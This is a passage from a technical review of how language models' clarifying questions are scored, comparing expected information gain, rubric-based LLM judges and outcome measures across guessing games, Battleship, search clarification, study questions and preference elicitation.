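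Huang and colleagues played the games with two different answering models. These are the results for the larger pool, which mixes animals, places, foods and objects:

| Guesser | nEIG, GPT-5-mini answering | Success | nEIG, Qwen3-30B answering | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.156 | 17% | 0.178 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.156 | 23% | 0.169 | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.167 | 28% | 0.154 | 27% |
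| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.177 | 48% | 0.168 | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.203 | 42% | 0.225 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 0.205 | 54% | 0.211 | 40% |

When GPT-5-mini answered, the rank correlation between the guessers' scores and their success rates was 0.89. When Qwen answered, it was only 0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash had the second-lowest score but the highest success rate. In a second pool, which contained objects, the correlation was 0.77 with either answerer. Six models are too few to establish the relationship precisely, and one or two swaps in rank would change any of these correlations considerably. Still, in two of the four comparisons, the guesser with the highest score was not the most successful.

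Wrong answers from GPT-5-mini can't explain the low success rates. Only 0.1% of its answers were wrong among the 1,669 for which two stronger models agreed on a definite yes or no.

The turn-by-turn results give more detail on where games go wrong. Entropy falls steeply while models ask broad questions, such as whether the thing is alive, and then levels off. At the end, the evaluator's belief is still about as uncertain as a choice between a few equally likely candidates. Telling similar candidates apart takes more specific questions, which more often have no clear answer. When asked whether a Christmas tree is a living thing, two of three answering models and a human annotator said "pass", while the third model said no. Huang and colleagues found that the share of belief on candidates that would get a "pass" usually grows as the game goes on. Some strong models do well anyway, because they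 treat a "pass" as partial evidence instead of a wasted turn.

### Enough information and still no win

Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogue and showed that a player can fail even after collecting good evidence. In one of their case studies, Qwen3-4B learned that the target was something like a bear, then went back to candidates that didn't fit and guessed wrongly. In another, it kept asking about materials and chemistry when it needed to ask what the object was and what it did.

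In the city game, with the list hidden and reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B gained 4.95 of the available 5.32 bits but won only 8% of its games. The remaining uncertainty averaged 0.37 bits, less than the 1 bit needed to choose between two equally likely cities. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 5% more information but won ten times as often. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B still lost 6% of its games, although by the evaluator's count its questions had gained all the available information.

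Part of the explanation is that the evaluator and the guesser were choosing from different sets of cities. The evaluator's list had 40 cities, but a guesser that never saw it had to consider every large city in the world. If only one city on the list is in a given country, learning the country identifies the city for the evaluator, while the guesser may still have several to try. This mismatch is the reference belief problem from the previous section, and here it makes questions look more useful than they were to the guesser. The model that crossed cities off the list was also small and may have removed some by mistake.

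Reasoning did help the guessers. Switching it on raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 8% to 94% with the list hidden, and from 77% to 100% with the list shown. To see whether better questions were the reason, Pedrozo and colleagues extracted the alternative questions the models had considered while reasoning and computed the information gain of each. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered almost ten questions a turn and picked the one with the highest gain only 19% of the time.

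This comparison uses hindsight, so it doesn't establish that the models judged poorly. With the list shown, the best alternatives averaged 1.40 bits for Qwen3-30B and 1.11 bits for Qwen3-8B. Both figures exceed the 1-bit limit on the expected gain of a yes/no question, so they must be realised gains. Measured this way, a lucky guess such as "Is it Tokyo?" can look like the best choice. A fair test of the models' judgement would compare the *expected* gains of the alternatives.

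### Better questions and better shots in Battleship

In Battleship, researchers can improve the questions without changing how the player uses the answers. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, a player has 15 yes/no questions and 40 shots to find ships hidden on an 8×8 board, and chooses each turn whether to ask or shoot. The study recorded 126 games between 42 people, then had models play the same 18 boards.

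The program keeps a sample of boards that fit everything seen so far. It translates each question into Python code and runs the code on the sampled boards to count how many give a "yes". Since answers may be wrong 10% of the time, a question can gain at most 0.531 bits. To improve the questions, the language model proposes up to ten and the program asks the one with the highest expected gain.

This raised the average information gain by as much as 0.227 bits, to 94% of the maximum. It also nearly eliminated questions that could teach the player nothing, which had made up 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's. But the better questions hardly improved their play. They added only 0.021 to 0.026 to the targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares hit.

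The large improvement came when the program also chose the shots, using the same sample of boards, and decided when to ask and when to shoot. Llama 4 Scout's targeting score rose from 0.367 to 0.764 and GPT-4o's from 0.450 to 0.782, compared with 0.716 for GPT-5 without help. The share of matched comparisons in which Llama 4 Scout beat the human players rose from 8% to about 82%. GPT-5 gained little from help with questions or shots, perhaps because it already did something similar in its own reasoning.

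This helps reconcile the Battleship result with BED-LLM's success. BED-LLM makes its final guess from the same filtered list that it uses to score questions, so the information from each answer carries over directly to the guess. In Battleship, the weaker models received better answers but had to work out for themselves what those answers implied about 64 squares. The Battleship study also included *Guess Who?*, where players identify a person from features such as age and facial hair. Llama 4 Scout's success rose from 30.0% to 72.4% and GPT-4o's from 61.7% to 90.0%, but the program again helped with both the questions and the moves, so we can't tell how much the questions contributed.

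The number of questions predicts success no better than their quality does. Among the human pairs, those who asked more questions hit more ships, with a correlation of 0.68. But people and GPT-5 asked only about eight questions a game, while the weaker models asked 14 or 15 and tended to ask them all at the start. A player who saves some questions for later can ask about what earlier shots revealed.

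### How good are the questions people think of?

People don't ask the most informative question available either. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024), in *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, scored 605 questions that 40 people had written for *Question Asking as Program Generation*. Each person saw a partly revealed 6×6 Battleship board and wrote one question that could be answered in a single word. The average question had an expected gain of 1.27 bits, while the best had 3.61, but the player would have learned something from 97% of the questions.

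The language models were far less reliable. GPT-4 averaged 0.77 bits even after seeing examples of human questions, and only 59% of its questions were informative at all. Many asked about something already visible on the board, and showing the model a picture of the board didn't help. When a program picked the highest-scoring of five sampled questions, the models came close to the human average, and with ten they passed it. They still fell short of the best tenth or fifth of human questions.

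Nobody played on from these boards, so the study doesn't show whether a 3.61-bit question leads to better shots than a 1.27-bit one. People may have good reasons to ask less informative questions. Grand and colleagues cite earlier findings that people consider only a few possibilities at a time and prefer questions with answers that are easy to interpret.

### Knowing when to keep asking

An average score per question doesn't measure how long a model keeps asking. This matters little in the twenty-questions games, where models used 16 to 19 of their 20 turns on average. It matters much more in Huang and colleagues' logic puzzles, where a model gets some rules and facts about a person called Alice and may ask for one missing fact at a time. With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.8 turns and gathered enough facts to settle the answer in 40.5% of puzzles, while GPT-5 averaged 4.7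 turns and did so in 95.5%.

To test whether stopping early was the cause, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer that a model gave before it had asked three questions, but did not restrict what it could ask. Qwen3-30B then collected enough facts in 53.2% of puzzles, up from 27.5%, and Qwen3-4B in 65.7%, up from 56.0%. GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-20B, which were already above 80%, barely changed. The rejection is itself a hint that something is missing, which may explain part of the gain. Even so, the Qwen3 models could evidently ask useful questions that they would otherwise have skipped.

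Early on-target questions also predict success less well when more information is missing. When a puzzle lacked one fact, models whose first three questions were more often on target collected enough information more often, with a correlation of 0.60 across models. With three facts missing, that correlation fell to −0.05, while the correlation between the number of turns and collecting enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66. A model whose first on-target question was its second did nearly as well as one whose first question was on target.

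The answerer in these puzzles chose whichever answer consistent with the puzzle would delay the solution longest, so the worst case is a more relevant guide than the average. Models did better with a cooperative answerer. But in similar tasks about gene networks, even when the answers were as helpful as possible, four models collected enough information 25 to 39 percentage points less often with four facts missing than with one.

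The order of questions can also matter, even when the total information is the same, though an ideal reasoner would reach the same belief in any order. Huang and colleagues built medical cases from diagnostic flowcharts, where one finding determines which test makes sense next. In cases with three missing findings, GPT-5-mini chose the right recommendation 82% of the time when it collected all three in the flowchart's order, and 62% when it collected them in another order. Harder cases may have led it to ask in the wrong order, so the order may not account for the whole gap.

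## Do information scores grade questions better than rubrics and LLM judges?

In the guessing games, evaluators had a list of candidates and a known right answer, so they could compute an information score and check it against the result. A search query such as "Java" comes with neither. Evaluators of search engines and work assistants therefore usually write a rubric and have a language model grade the questions. To use an information score instead, they would first have to build a set of hypotheses, which is worth doing only if the score identifies better questions.

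### What the judges mark

Siro and colleagues have language models grade questions at two stages. GPT-4 or a smaller model first writes candidate questions for a search query, then marks each one from 1 to 10 for relevance and for its potential to clarify what the user wants. The ten questions with the highest weighted sum of the two marks go forward. The three GPT-4o judges then apply the seven-part rubric described earlier.

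The judges' overall marks closely follow their marks for most individual qualities. The rank correlation with overall quality is 0.90 for usefulness, 0.85 for clear wording and 0.81 for staying on topic, but only 0.08 for needless technical material. The judges may be forming one general impression and marking most qualities to match. One way of prompting GPT-4 produced questions that averaged 23.5 words and required a college reading level. The judges marked these questions as more complex but still often placed them second among five sets.

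Somasekharan and colleagues give their judge a different kind of rubric, with seven fields for a whole conversation. Only three concern the questions. *Recall* is the share of planted faults that the assistant raised, *precision* is the share of its questions aimed at a planted fault, and the third is the number of contradictions it flagged with an explicit warning. The other four cover the final problem statement, whether the assistant reached it through the conversation, whether it kept to the user's intent, and whether it contradicted anything the user had said.

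Precision can unfairly penalize sensible questions. In one case, a user asks for the steady flow of heat through a slab but supplies the equation for heat that changes over time. The assistant asks how long the slab is and how hot it is at each end, which anyone solving the problem would need to know. All three questions count as misses because the planted fault was the contradiction. The assistant deserves its low recall, since it dropped the time-dependent part of the equation without telling the user, but its zero for precision mostly reflects what the benchmark's builders chose to plant.

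### How often judges agree with people

To check their LLM judges, Siro and colleagues had crowdworkers rank the questions in 200 sets, each with one question from each of five sources. On average, the workers and the judges both put the same GPT-4 prompting method first and the human-written questions last. Two random orderings of five sources would agree on both first and last place one time in twenty. The order of the middle three varied, even among the judges. Because the comparison uses averages for each source, it supports using judges to choose a question generator, but it doesn't show that a judge can pick the better of two questions for a particular query.

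The top-rated questions also led to better search results than questions from a plain GPT-4 prompt in 23 of the 28 comparisons Siro and colleagues made, using four search programs and seven measures of quality. The judges rated these questions 3.8 points higher for usefulness on a ten-point scale, but with a standard keyword search, the share of queries whose first result was relevant rose only from 35.0% to 37.7%. The judges therefore ranked the two sets correctly but probably exaggerated the difference between them.

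An information score might have produced much the same ranking, because questions with more possible answers can yield more bits of information. About 81% of the human-written questions called for a yes or no, while 73% of the top-rated questions offered several options, such as Java the programming language, the island or the coffee.

Somasekharan and colleagues report agreement case by case. One expert graded 80 conversations with the same rubric as the judges, without seeing their marks. For most fields, the paper gives Cohen's *kappa*, a measure that corrects for lucky agreement:

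$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

It is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

| What the judge graded | Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final problem statement is correct | Kappa | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Correct, and the assistant raised every fault | Kappa | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
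| Assistant didn't contradict the user | Kappa | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Contradictions flagged with a warning | Kappa | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| User's intent preserved | Kappa | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Recall | Rank correlation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Precision | Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The first two rows are the benchmark's main measures. They are rough estimates because there are only 80 cases, and the 95% interval around the first 0.47 runs from 0.31 to 0.63. Kappa can also be low when graders usually agree. Gemini and the expert gave the same verdict on contradicting the user in 83.8% of cases, but they would have agreed in about 80% by chance because most conversations passed.

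The contrast is large, even though kappas and correlations aren't on the same scale. The judges were excellent at matching questions to a list of known faults, and their recall scores were off by only 0.02 to 0.06 on average. But they were close to useless at deciding whether the final specification still served the user's purpose. The second row falls in between, perhaps because its verdict is all or nothing, so disagreement about a single question can reverse it.

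One such disagreement concerned a hydraulic jump, a place in a channel where fast, shallow water suddenly becomes slower and deeper. The user wanted to apply Bernoulli's equation, which assumes that the water loses no energy. The assistant pointed out that water loses a lot of energy in a jump and asked how to account for the loss. The expert and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave full credit for pointing out the problem, and GPT-5.2 gave none.

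### Clearer rubrics

The obvious remedy is to rewrite the parts of a rubric that judges read differently. Han and Kim (October 2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five models from three companies, which graded news summaries, medical conversations and chat dialogues. They split each rubric into clauses and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite those on which the models disagreed most. They never used human grades to choose or edit a clause.

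On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles more than two graders. Their agreement with human experts, measured by rank correlation, did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

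They also rewrote an equal number of clauses picked at random from the rest. On the summaries, this hardly changed how much the judges agreed with one another, so choosing the contested clauses did affect consensus. But on all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the random edits than after the targeted ones, though those gaps could be due to chance.

None of the graded items was a clarifying question, so the result applies here only by analogy. It is still a reason to discount the agreement among Siro and colleagues' three judges, which was above 0.90 for most qualities and sources, because all three are copies of the same model. In the same study, strong agreement among judges did not always mean accuracy. When judges and people compared simulated answers for naturalness, each group agreed strongly within itself, but the judges matched the people only 53% of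 the time, with three verdicts to choose from.

### One large judgement or many small ones

Choudhury and colleagues directly compared a model's own judgement with an information score in BED-LLM's game of twenty questions. GPT-4o proposed the candidate questions in both versions. In one, it also picked the question it judged most informative, and in the other the program chose by expected information gain. The table gives the success rates in percent, including those from the earlier test in which the model simply asked.

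| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model just asks | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model picks from the candidates | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| The program computes the gain | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The calculation's choices did 22 to 36 points better than the model's own. On celebrities, picking from a list of good candidates barely helped the model.

Both methods rely on the same model's knowledge. To score 15 questions against 15 candidate animals, the program collects 225 small predictions, such as whether a penguin would get a "yes" to "Does it breathe air?", and combines them arithmetically. A model that picks a question itself has to do all of this at once. Similarly, in the benchmark of scientific problems, judges were far more reliable on narrow matching than on broad verdicts.

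People also tend to agree with models on these small factual points. Huang and colleagues had an annotator answer 300 questions from their games without seeing any model's answers. The small Qwen model that supplies the answers for their information score matched the annotator on 91% of questions in one pool and 93% in the other. Most disagreements were about category boundaries, such as whether a T-Rex is a living thing.

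The comparison in BED-LLM favors the calculation in three ways, although both methods chose from the same model's proposals. The calculation used far more computing than a single choice by the judge, and a judge given a similar amount of computing might do better, for instance by sorting the animals for each question before choosing. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models that reason at length can do part of the calculation themselves. Finally, the methods were compared on winning a guessing game, the task that information gain suits best. The result therefore shows that, at least for GPT-4o, a model's impression of informativeness is a poor substitute for calculating it. It doesn't show whether clarifying questions should be chosen for their informativeness.

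The same limit applies to the blinded comparison by Huang and colleagues, in which the annotator agreed with the information score in 153 of 200 pairs. Each pair contained one question by Qwen3-30B and one by GPT-5-mini, both from the same point in a game. The annotator saw the candidates and the conversation so far, but not the hidden object, the scores or the models' names. Agreement was 86.5% when the annotator was most confident and about 71% otherwise. It was also lower when the two scores were close.

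The annotator judged only how well each question would narrow the possibilities, so the study supports the program's estimate of uncertainty reduction but doesn't test overall question quality. The study also had only one annotator, so we can't tell how often two people would have agreed, and 76.5% might be close to the best possible figure or well short of it.

### Exam results as the standard

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, compared an information score, a judge's grade and an outcome score on the same questions. These are questions a student might ask while reading a textbook, so they ask for explanations and don't clarify a request. The method, called QUEST, works in four steps:

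1. GPT-4o-mini reads a section of a college textbook and asks a question about it.

2. A second copy of the model answers from general knowledge.

3. A third copy plays a student who takes the end-of-chapter exam with only the questions and answers to study from, and not the textbook.

4. A fourth copy marks the exam.

The benefit of question $i$ is the average of two differences in exam score:

$$u_i = \tfrac12\,(s_{i} - s_{\text{none}}) + \tfrac12\,(s_{\text{all}} - s_{\text{all but } i})$$

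One measure of a question's value is how much it helps when it is the only study material. Another is how much the score drops when the question is removed from the full set. A question that duplicates another can do well on the first measure and earn no credit on the second.

Lee and colleagues compared this benefit with a number they call expected information gain and with *salience*, a language model's grade from 1 to 5 for how much the text needs an answer to the question. In a separate study, eight volunteers rated questions for usefulness.

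| Score | Correlation with exam benefit | Correlation with volunteers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Exam benefit | | 0.321 |
| Salience | 0.097 | −0.007 |
| "Expected information gain" | −0.022 | −0.219 |
| Similarity in meaning to an exam question | 0.250 | |

They also trained GPT-4o-mini to ask questions, using only examples that passed one of three filters: an exam benefit above 0.1, a salience of 5, or an information score above zero. The model trained on exam benefit led to the highest exam scores in every subject. Each of the other two filters raised the score it selected for but did not improve exam results. On average, the simulated student scored 55.1% with questions from the model trained on exam benefit, 46.5% with the best prompting method and 23.9% with nothing to study.

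This result seems to count against both rivals, and most strongly against information gain. But the test favours exam benefit, because the same kind of simulated student supplied the training signal and took the final exams.

### What the first token measures

To estimate the information gain of a question, Lee and colleagues show a model the text and the question, and compute the entropy of its prediction for the first token of the answer. They then add the first token of the correct answer to the prompt and compute the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. The score is the first entropy minus the second.

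Suppose the text is about heat and temperature, and treat each word as one token. The probabilities here are invented.

| Question | Likely first words | Entropy (bits) | Likely second words | Entropy (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does temperature depend on the amount of a substance? | "No" 50%, "Yes" 50% | 1 | After "No": full stop 90%, comma 10% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Why does a bigger pot of hot oil hold more heat? | "Heat" 90%, "Because" 10% | 0.469 | After "Heat": "is", "depends", "increases" or "grows", 25% each | 2 | −1.531 |

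The second question scores far lower because its answer opens with a predictable word and continues with a less predictable one. The score does not depend on what the student would learn from it.

Expected information gain compares uncertainty about one unknown before and after an answer. This score instead compares uncertainty about the first word of an answer with uncertainty about the second, and neither word is an unknown that the student needs to resolve. The score also uses the correct answer instead of averaging over the possible ones, so at best it would be a realised gain, not an expected one. The model also reads the textbook section before predicting the answer, so its uncertainty isn't that of a student who lacks the material.

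Lee and colleagues report several negative averages for this score, but true expected information gain is never negative. A filter that kept questions with true expected information gain above zero would let nearly all of them through. The test is therefore evidence against a poor stand-in and provides hardly any evidence about expected information gain itself.

A proper version would first define the unknown, for example which answer to each exam question is right. It would then record the student's probabilities for those answers and average the drop in entropy over the replies a teacher might give. This score would probably track exam benefit much more closely, because it would be based on the same exam. It would also require knowing what is on the exam, as does the best predictor in the table, similarity to an exam question.

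### Why the volunteers' ratings came out negative

Most of the −0.219 correlation may come from how Lee and colleagues chose the questions, rather than from people disliking questions with high information scores. Each volunteer saw sets of three questions, one high only in exam benefit, one high only in salience and one high only in the information score. A question high on one measure had to fall outside the top fifth on the others.

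Questions high in exam benefit got an average usefulness rating of 3.96 out of 5, compared with 2.97 for salient questions and 3.00 for questions with a high information score. The most useful question in a set was usually the one chosen because its information score was not high. If we mark the high-information question in each set with a 1 and the other two with a 0, the averages and their spread imply a correlation with the ratings of roughly −0.2. This design could produce that correlation even if the information score were unrelated to usefulness.

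The volunteers' preference for questions with high exam benefit is better supported. It appeared in both their rankings and their ratings, and they had just worked through some exam problems themselves. But this also meant they judged usefulness with an exam in mind, which favours a score built on exams.

The salience grade had a fairer test than the information score because the model that gave it was used for the task it was trained on. The grade's correlation of 0.097 with exam benefit is distinguishable from zero, but it would account for only about 1% of the variation. In chemistry, "What are the 'Twelve Principles of Green Chemistry'?" got a low salience grade but helped on the exam, while a question about what happens to an atom's charge when it gains or loses electrons got a high grade and didn't help. The model graded importance to the text without any information about the exam,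 so it could hardly be expected to predict what the examiners would ask.

Exam benefit is a noisy standard, which weakens every correlation with it. The chapters used for these correlations averaged between 7 and 14 exam questions, so one extra right answer can raise a score by 7 to 14 points. The simulated student was told to answer only from the study material, yet it scored 61.2% in sociology with nothing to study and 60.7% after studying the plainly prompted questions. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as the student in chemistry, with the same questions and answers, lowered the exam score from 41.4% to 17.3%. A question's benefit evidently depends heavily on which model is used as the student.

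### What a judge can notice

A judge has advantages that these tests don't measure. For the restaurant booking, the assistant could ask "Does anyone in the group have a nut allergy?" or "Is anybody going to make a fuss about nuts?" Both questions have the same possible answers and concern the same unknown, so a program that calculates expected information gain from the probability of a "yes" for each kind of group would score them nearly the same. In principle, the score could allow for users who take offence and refuse to answer, but somebody would have to model that. A judge whose rubric mentions politeness can mark the second question down.

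A judge can also penalise a question for being hard to read or for packing several questions into one, which information gain rewards. Somasekharan and colleagues forbid packed questions in their instructions to the assistant, and a rubric could just as easily include that rule. The judge still has to give the fault enough weight. Siro and colleagues' judges noticed needless complexity but mostly ignored it in their overall marks.

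The largest advantage of a judge is that it needs no list of hypotheses, so it can grade a question about any request, including one where nobody has worked out what the user might mean. An information score computed from an incomplete list can lead an assistant to be confident in a wrong answer, as when the assistant settled on a tortoise while the user was thinking of a frog. A judge can overlook the same possibility.

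Judging is also cheap. Somasekharan and colleagues spent about $151 to grade five models on 1,142 cases, or under three cents a conversation, with three calls to the judge for each conversation. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method needs 125 calls to choose one question, but those calls can be much shorter. Measuring exam benefit took about 5,500 to 10,500 calls per subject and cost less than a dollar with GPT-4o-mini.

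An assistant could use both kinds of score by having a judge remove rude, confusing or overloaded questions and then computing the information gain of the rest. The judge would check for faults that an information score misses, and it wouldn't have to compare the remaining questions, a task GPT-4o did badly in BED-LLM.

### Which comparisons are missing

The five studies that bear on this choice used different questions and different standards.

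| Study | Questions | What it compared | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury and colleagues | Guessing games | Information gain and the model's own pick | Games won |
| Huang and colleagues | Guessing games | Higher and lower information gain | One annotator's view of which question narrows more |
| Siro and colleagues | Web search | Sets of questions graded by a rubric | Crowdworkers' rankings and search results |
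| Somasekharan and colleagues | Scientific problems with planted faults | Three rubric judges | One expert's grades |
| Lee and colleagues | Study questions | Salience, the first-token score and exam benefit | Simulated exams and volunteers' ratings |

In a guessing game, choosing questions by information gain works better than letting a model choose unaided. For requests like those people make to assistants, none of the five studies has a rubric judge and a sound estimator of information gain choose from the same clarifying questions, then checks which choice leads to a better result. The studies also don't ask the people answering what they thought of the questions, as user studies of search do.

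Some of the material for such a test already exists. The search data that Siro and colleagues use list the possible meanings of each query and label which documents suit each meaning. The crowdworkers have ranked a thousand questions about these queries. Someone could treat the listed meanings as hypotheses, compute each question's information gain, and check whether it predicts the rankings and the search results better than the judges' marks do. A smaller test would show an LLM judge the 200 pairs from Huang and colleagues and check whether it sides with the annotator on more than 153 of them.

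## Do information criteria work when the unknown is a person's preferences?

Someone who wants help choosing what to read or watch has something less definite in mind than a player in a guessing game, who picks one object, such as a penguin, and sticks with it. Nobody can list every set of tastes a person might have, so the asker has to invent its own hypotheses. The answers are noisy, because a person who usually prefers science to politics will still sometimes pick the political article. People may also work out what they like while they answer, whereas the calculations so far assume that the unknown stays the same throughout. There is also no object to reveal at the end, so researchers can only check a learned preference against what the person chooses later.

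### Turning tastes into weights

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) handle the missing list and the noise by dividing the work between a language model and a small statistical model. Their system, OPEN, learns which news articles a person would like to read.

1. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles that might matter to readers, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.

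2. The statistical model describes a reader by a weight for each feature, positive if it attracts the reader and negative if it puts them off. It starts with a sample of invented readers, called personas. Their weights vary most on the features that GPT-4 ranked highest, and the spread shrinks in equal steps down the ranking.

3. The program considers comparisons between two options with two features each. There are 990 of these, and it picks the one with the highest expected information gain about the weights.

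4. GPT-4 puts the comparison into plain words and invents an example article for each option.

5. The reader picks an option. The program raises the probability of personas that would probably have picked the same one, and draws a new sample from the result.

To allow for noise, OPEN uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of picking option A depends on how far its total weight $u_A$ exceeds that of option B:

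$$p(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Suppose there are only two features, and the program compares an article about science with one about celebrities. Four personas start out equally likely.

| Persona | Science weight | Celebrity weight | Chance of picking science | Probability after the reader picks science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fan | 2 | −1 | 0.953 | 0.476 |
| Likes both | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
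| Likes neither | −1 | −1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Celebrity fan | −1 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.024 |

The answer has 1 bit of entropy, and an average of 0.64 bits would remain if the program knew the persona, so the question's expected information gain is 0.36 bits. The answer almost rules out the celebrity fan, but it can't distinguish the reader who likes both subjects from the one who likes neither, because a comparison only reveals differences between weights. This matters if the assistant has to decide whether to recommend anything, but not if it always has to recommend one of two articles.

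The starting belief strongly influences which questions OPEN asks. All personas have nearly the same weight for a feature that GPT-4 ranked low, so the expected information gain from asking about it is small. If a reader's one passion is a low-ranked subject, it will therefore be hard to discover, even though the program does the arithmetic correctly.

### OPEN with real readers

Handa and colleagues recruited 39 to 48 people online for each version of the experiment. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then said which article they preferred in each of 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. Either OPEN's statistical model or GPT-4, which read the conversation, predicted these choices. The score added up the improvement in accuracy over time, so methods that learned early scored higher.

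The cleanest test of the information criterion uses OPEN's predictor to compare OPEN's questions with two-option questions that GPT-4 chose by itself, and OPEN's questions did better. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions far outperformed two-option questions from either source. Choosing by information helped among two-option questions, but letting people answer in their own words apparently helped more, as it did in *GuessingGame*. The best combination was still OPEN's questions with OPEN's predictor, because GPT-4 predicted less well from the same answers. Handa and colleagues publish the scores as a chart, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

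The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old. A current model might ask better comparison questions without help, and would probably make better predictions from the answers.

Another of its findings should stay relevant longer. In one version, participants saw OPEN's chosen comparison as a row of feature codes and had to work out the meaning from a list. The predictions were significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". The program gave the comparison the same information score in both versions because its model of the reader did not allow for misunderstanding.

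Participants were also poor judges of their own preferences. When they ranked the ten features by importance, their rankings predicted their choices less well than OPEN's learned weights did. Those who answered GPT-4's two-option questions at first thought the questions had covered their preferences well, but their ratings dropped sharply after they saw the test articles. Ratings given straight after a conversation are therefore weak evidence that the questions were good.

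### Asking without a criterion

The open-ended questions in that study came from an earlier method, GATE, which has no information criterion. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer. Depending on which of the three versions of GATE was used, GPT-4 wrote yes/no questions, open-ended questions or invented cases for the user to judge.

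The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which online articles people would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what makes an email address valid. Some participants talked with GPT-4 for five minutes, while others wrote a description of their preferences or labelled existing articles. Everyone then judged new cases, and Li and colleagues measured the probability GPT-4 gave to each person's answers.

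GATE did better than the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons at the end of the conversation, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. The yes/no version did better in all of them, though the bread experiment was too small to establish a difference. So free questioning helps a model predict real people, but it is unclear how much a criterion would have added. In exploratory runs with simulated users, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between using uncertainty to choose which articles to show and choosing them at random.

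They also checked whether the conversations had changed people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people who had talked with GPT-4 and people who had written a description, and found no shift. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely. But the comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out, and writing a description may also have made people think about their preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. It seems this person had never fully worked out the preference, rather than changed their mind.

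Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, chose questions by information, but on a task close to a guessing game. In each of 150 shopping tasks, GPT-4 played a customer who wanted one of ten similar products, such as phone cases. Another copy of GPT-4 proposed eight yes/no questions and judged which products would fit each answer. The program then asked the question that would leave, on average, the least entropy about which product the customer wanted.

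It found the right product more often after three questions than two prompted versions of GPT-4 did after four. All three used the same rule to pick the final product, so the difference must come from the questions. The result held when similar products earned partial credit. This supports the criterion when the assistant already has a short list to choose from. It is weaker evidence about taste, because the customer wanted one particular item and the same model both predicted and gave the customer's answers.

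### Film tastes and ice cream

Choudhury and colleagues removed the list. They had OpenAI's o3 write a paragraph about the taste of each of 200 real people, based on that person's film ratings. A model given one of these paragraphs played the user, and the asker had five multiple-choice questions, each with "none of the above" as the last option.

BED-LLM worked much as it did in twenty questions, but its hypotheses were possible taste profiles. It used at least five profiles if the model could supply them, and chose from eight candidate questions each turn. After each answer, the asker recommended ten films, and the simulated user rated each from 1 to 5 for how well it suited the hidden paragraph describing that user's tastes.

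Choosing questions by the full information gain led to better-rated films than letting the model ask unaided, most clearly when the asker and the simulated user came from different model families. The advantage was smaller than in twenty questions. Choosing questions by the entropy of the answer alone did no better than the unaided model, although it had often done much better in the guessing games.

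The reason is the same one that made "Is it cute?" a poor question about animals. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking for someone's favourite ice cream flavour, which is hard to predict but reveals nothing about their taste in films. The problem is worse for preferences than for animals, because two people with the same film profile may still answer many questions differently.

The experiment's final test has a weak point. The model that answered the questions also rated the films, using a paragraph written by a third model. The 200 people whose real ratings are in the data never saw a question or a recommendation. A stronger test could hide some of those ratings from o3 and check whether the asker predicts them.

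### From broad questions to narrow ones

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) teaches a model what order to ask questions in, instead of scoring them. The method removes details from a complete film profile one at a time, starting with the most specific, and a model writes a question that would recover each one. Reversing the order gives a conversation that moves from genres to directors and then to finer details such as special effects.

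They trained a small model, Gemma 7B, on such conversations and let it question a simulated user up to ten times. The overlap in wording between the recovered profile and the true one rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. Asking broad questions before narrow ones is sensible, since a broad answer often rules out more profiles. But a broad question can still gain little information, for example if it asks about comedy and nearly everyone likes comedy. Word overlap gives no extra weight to the details that would change a recommendation.

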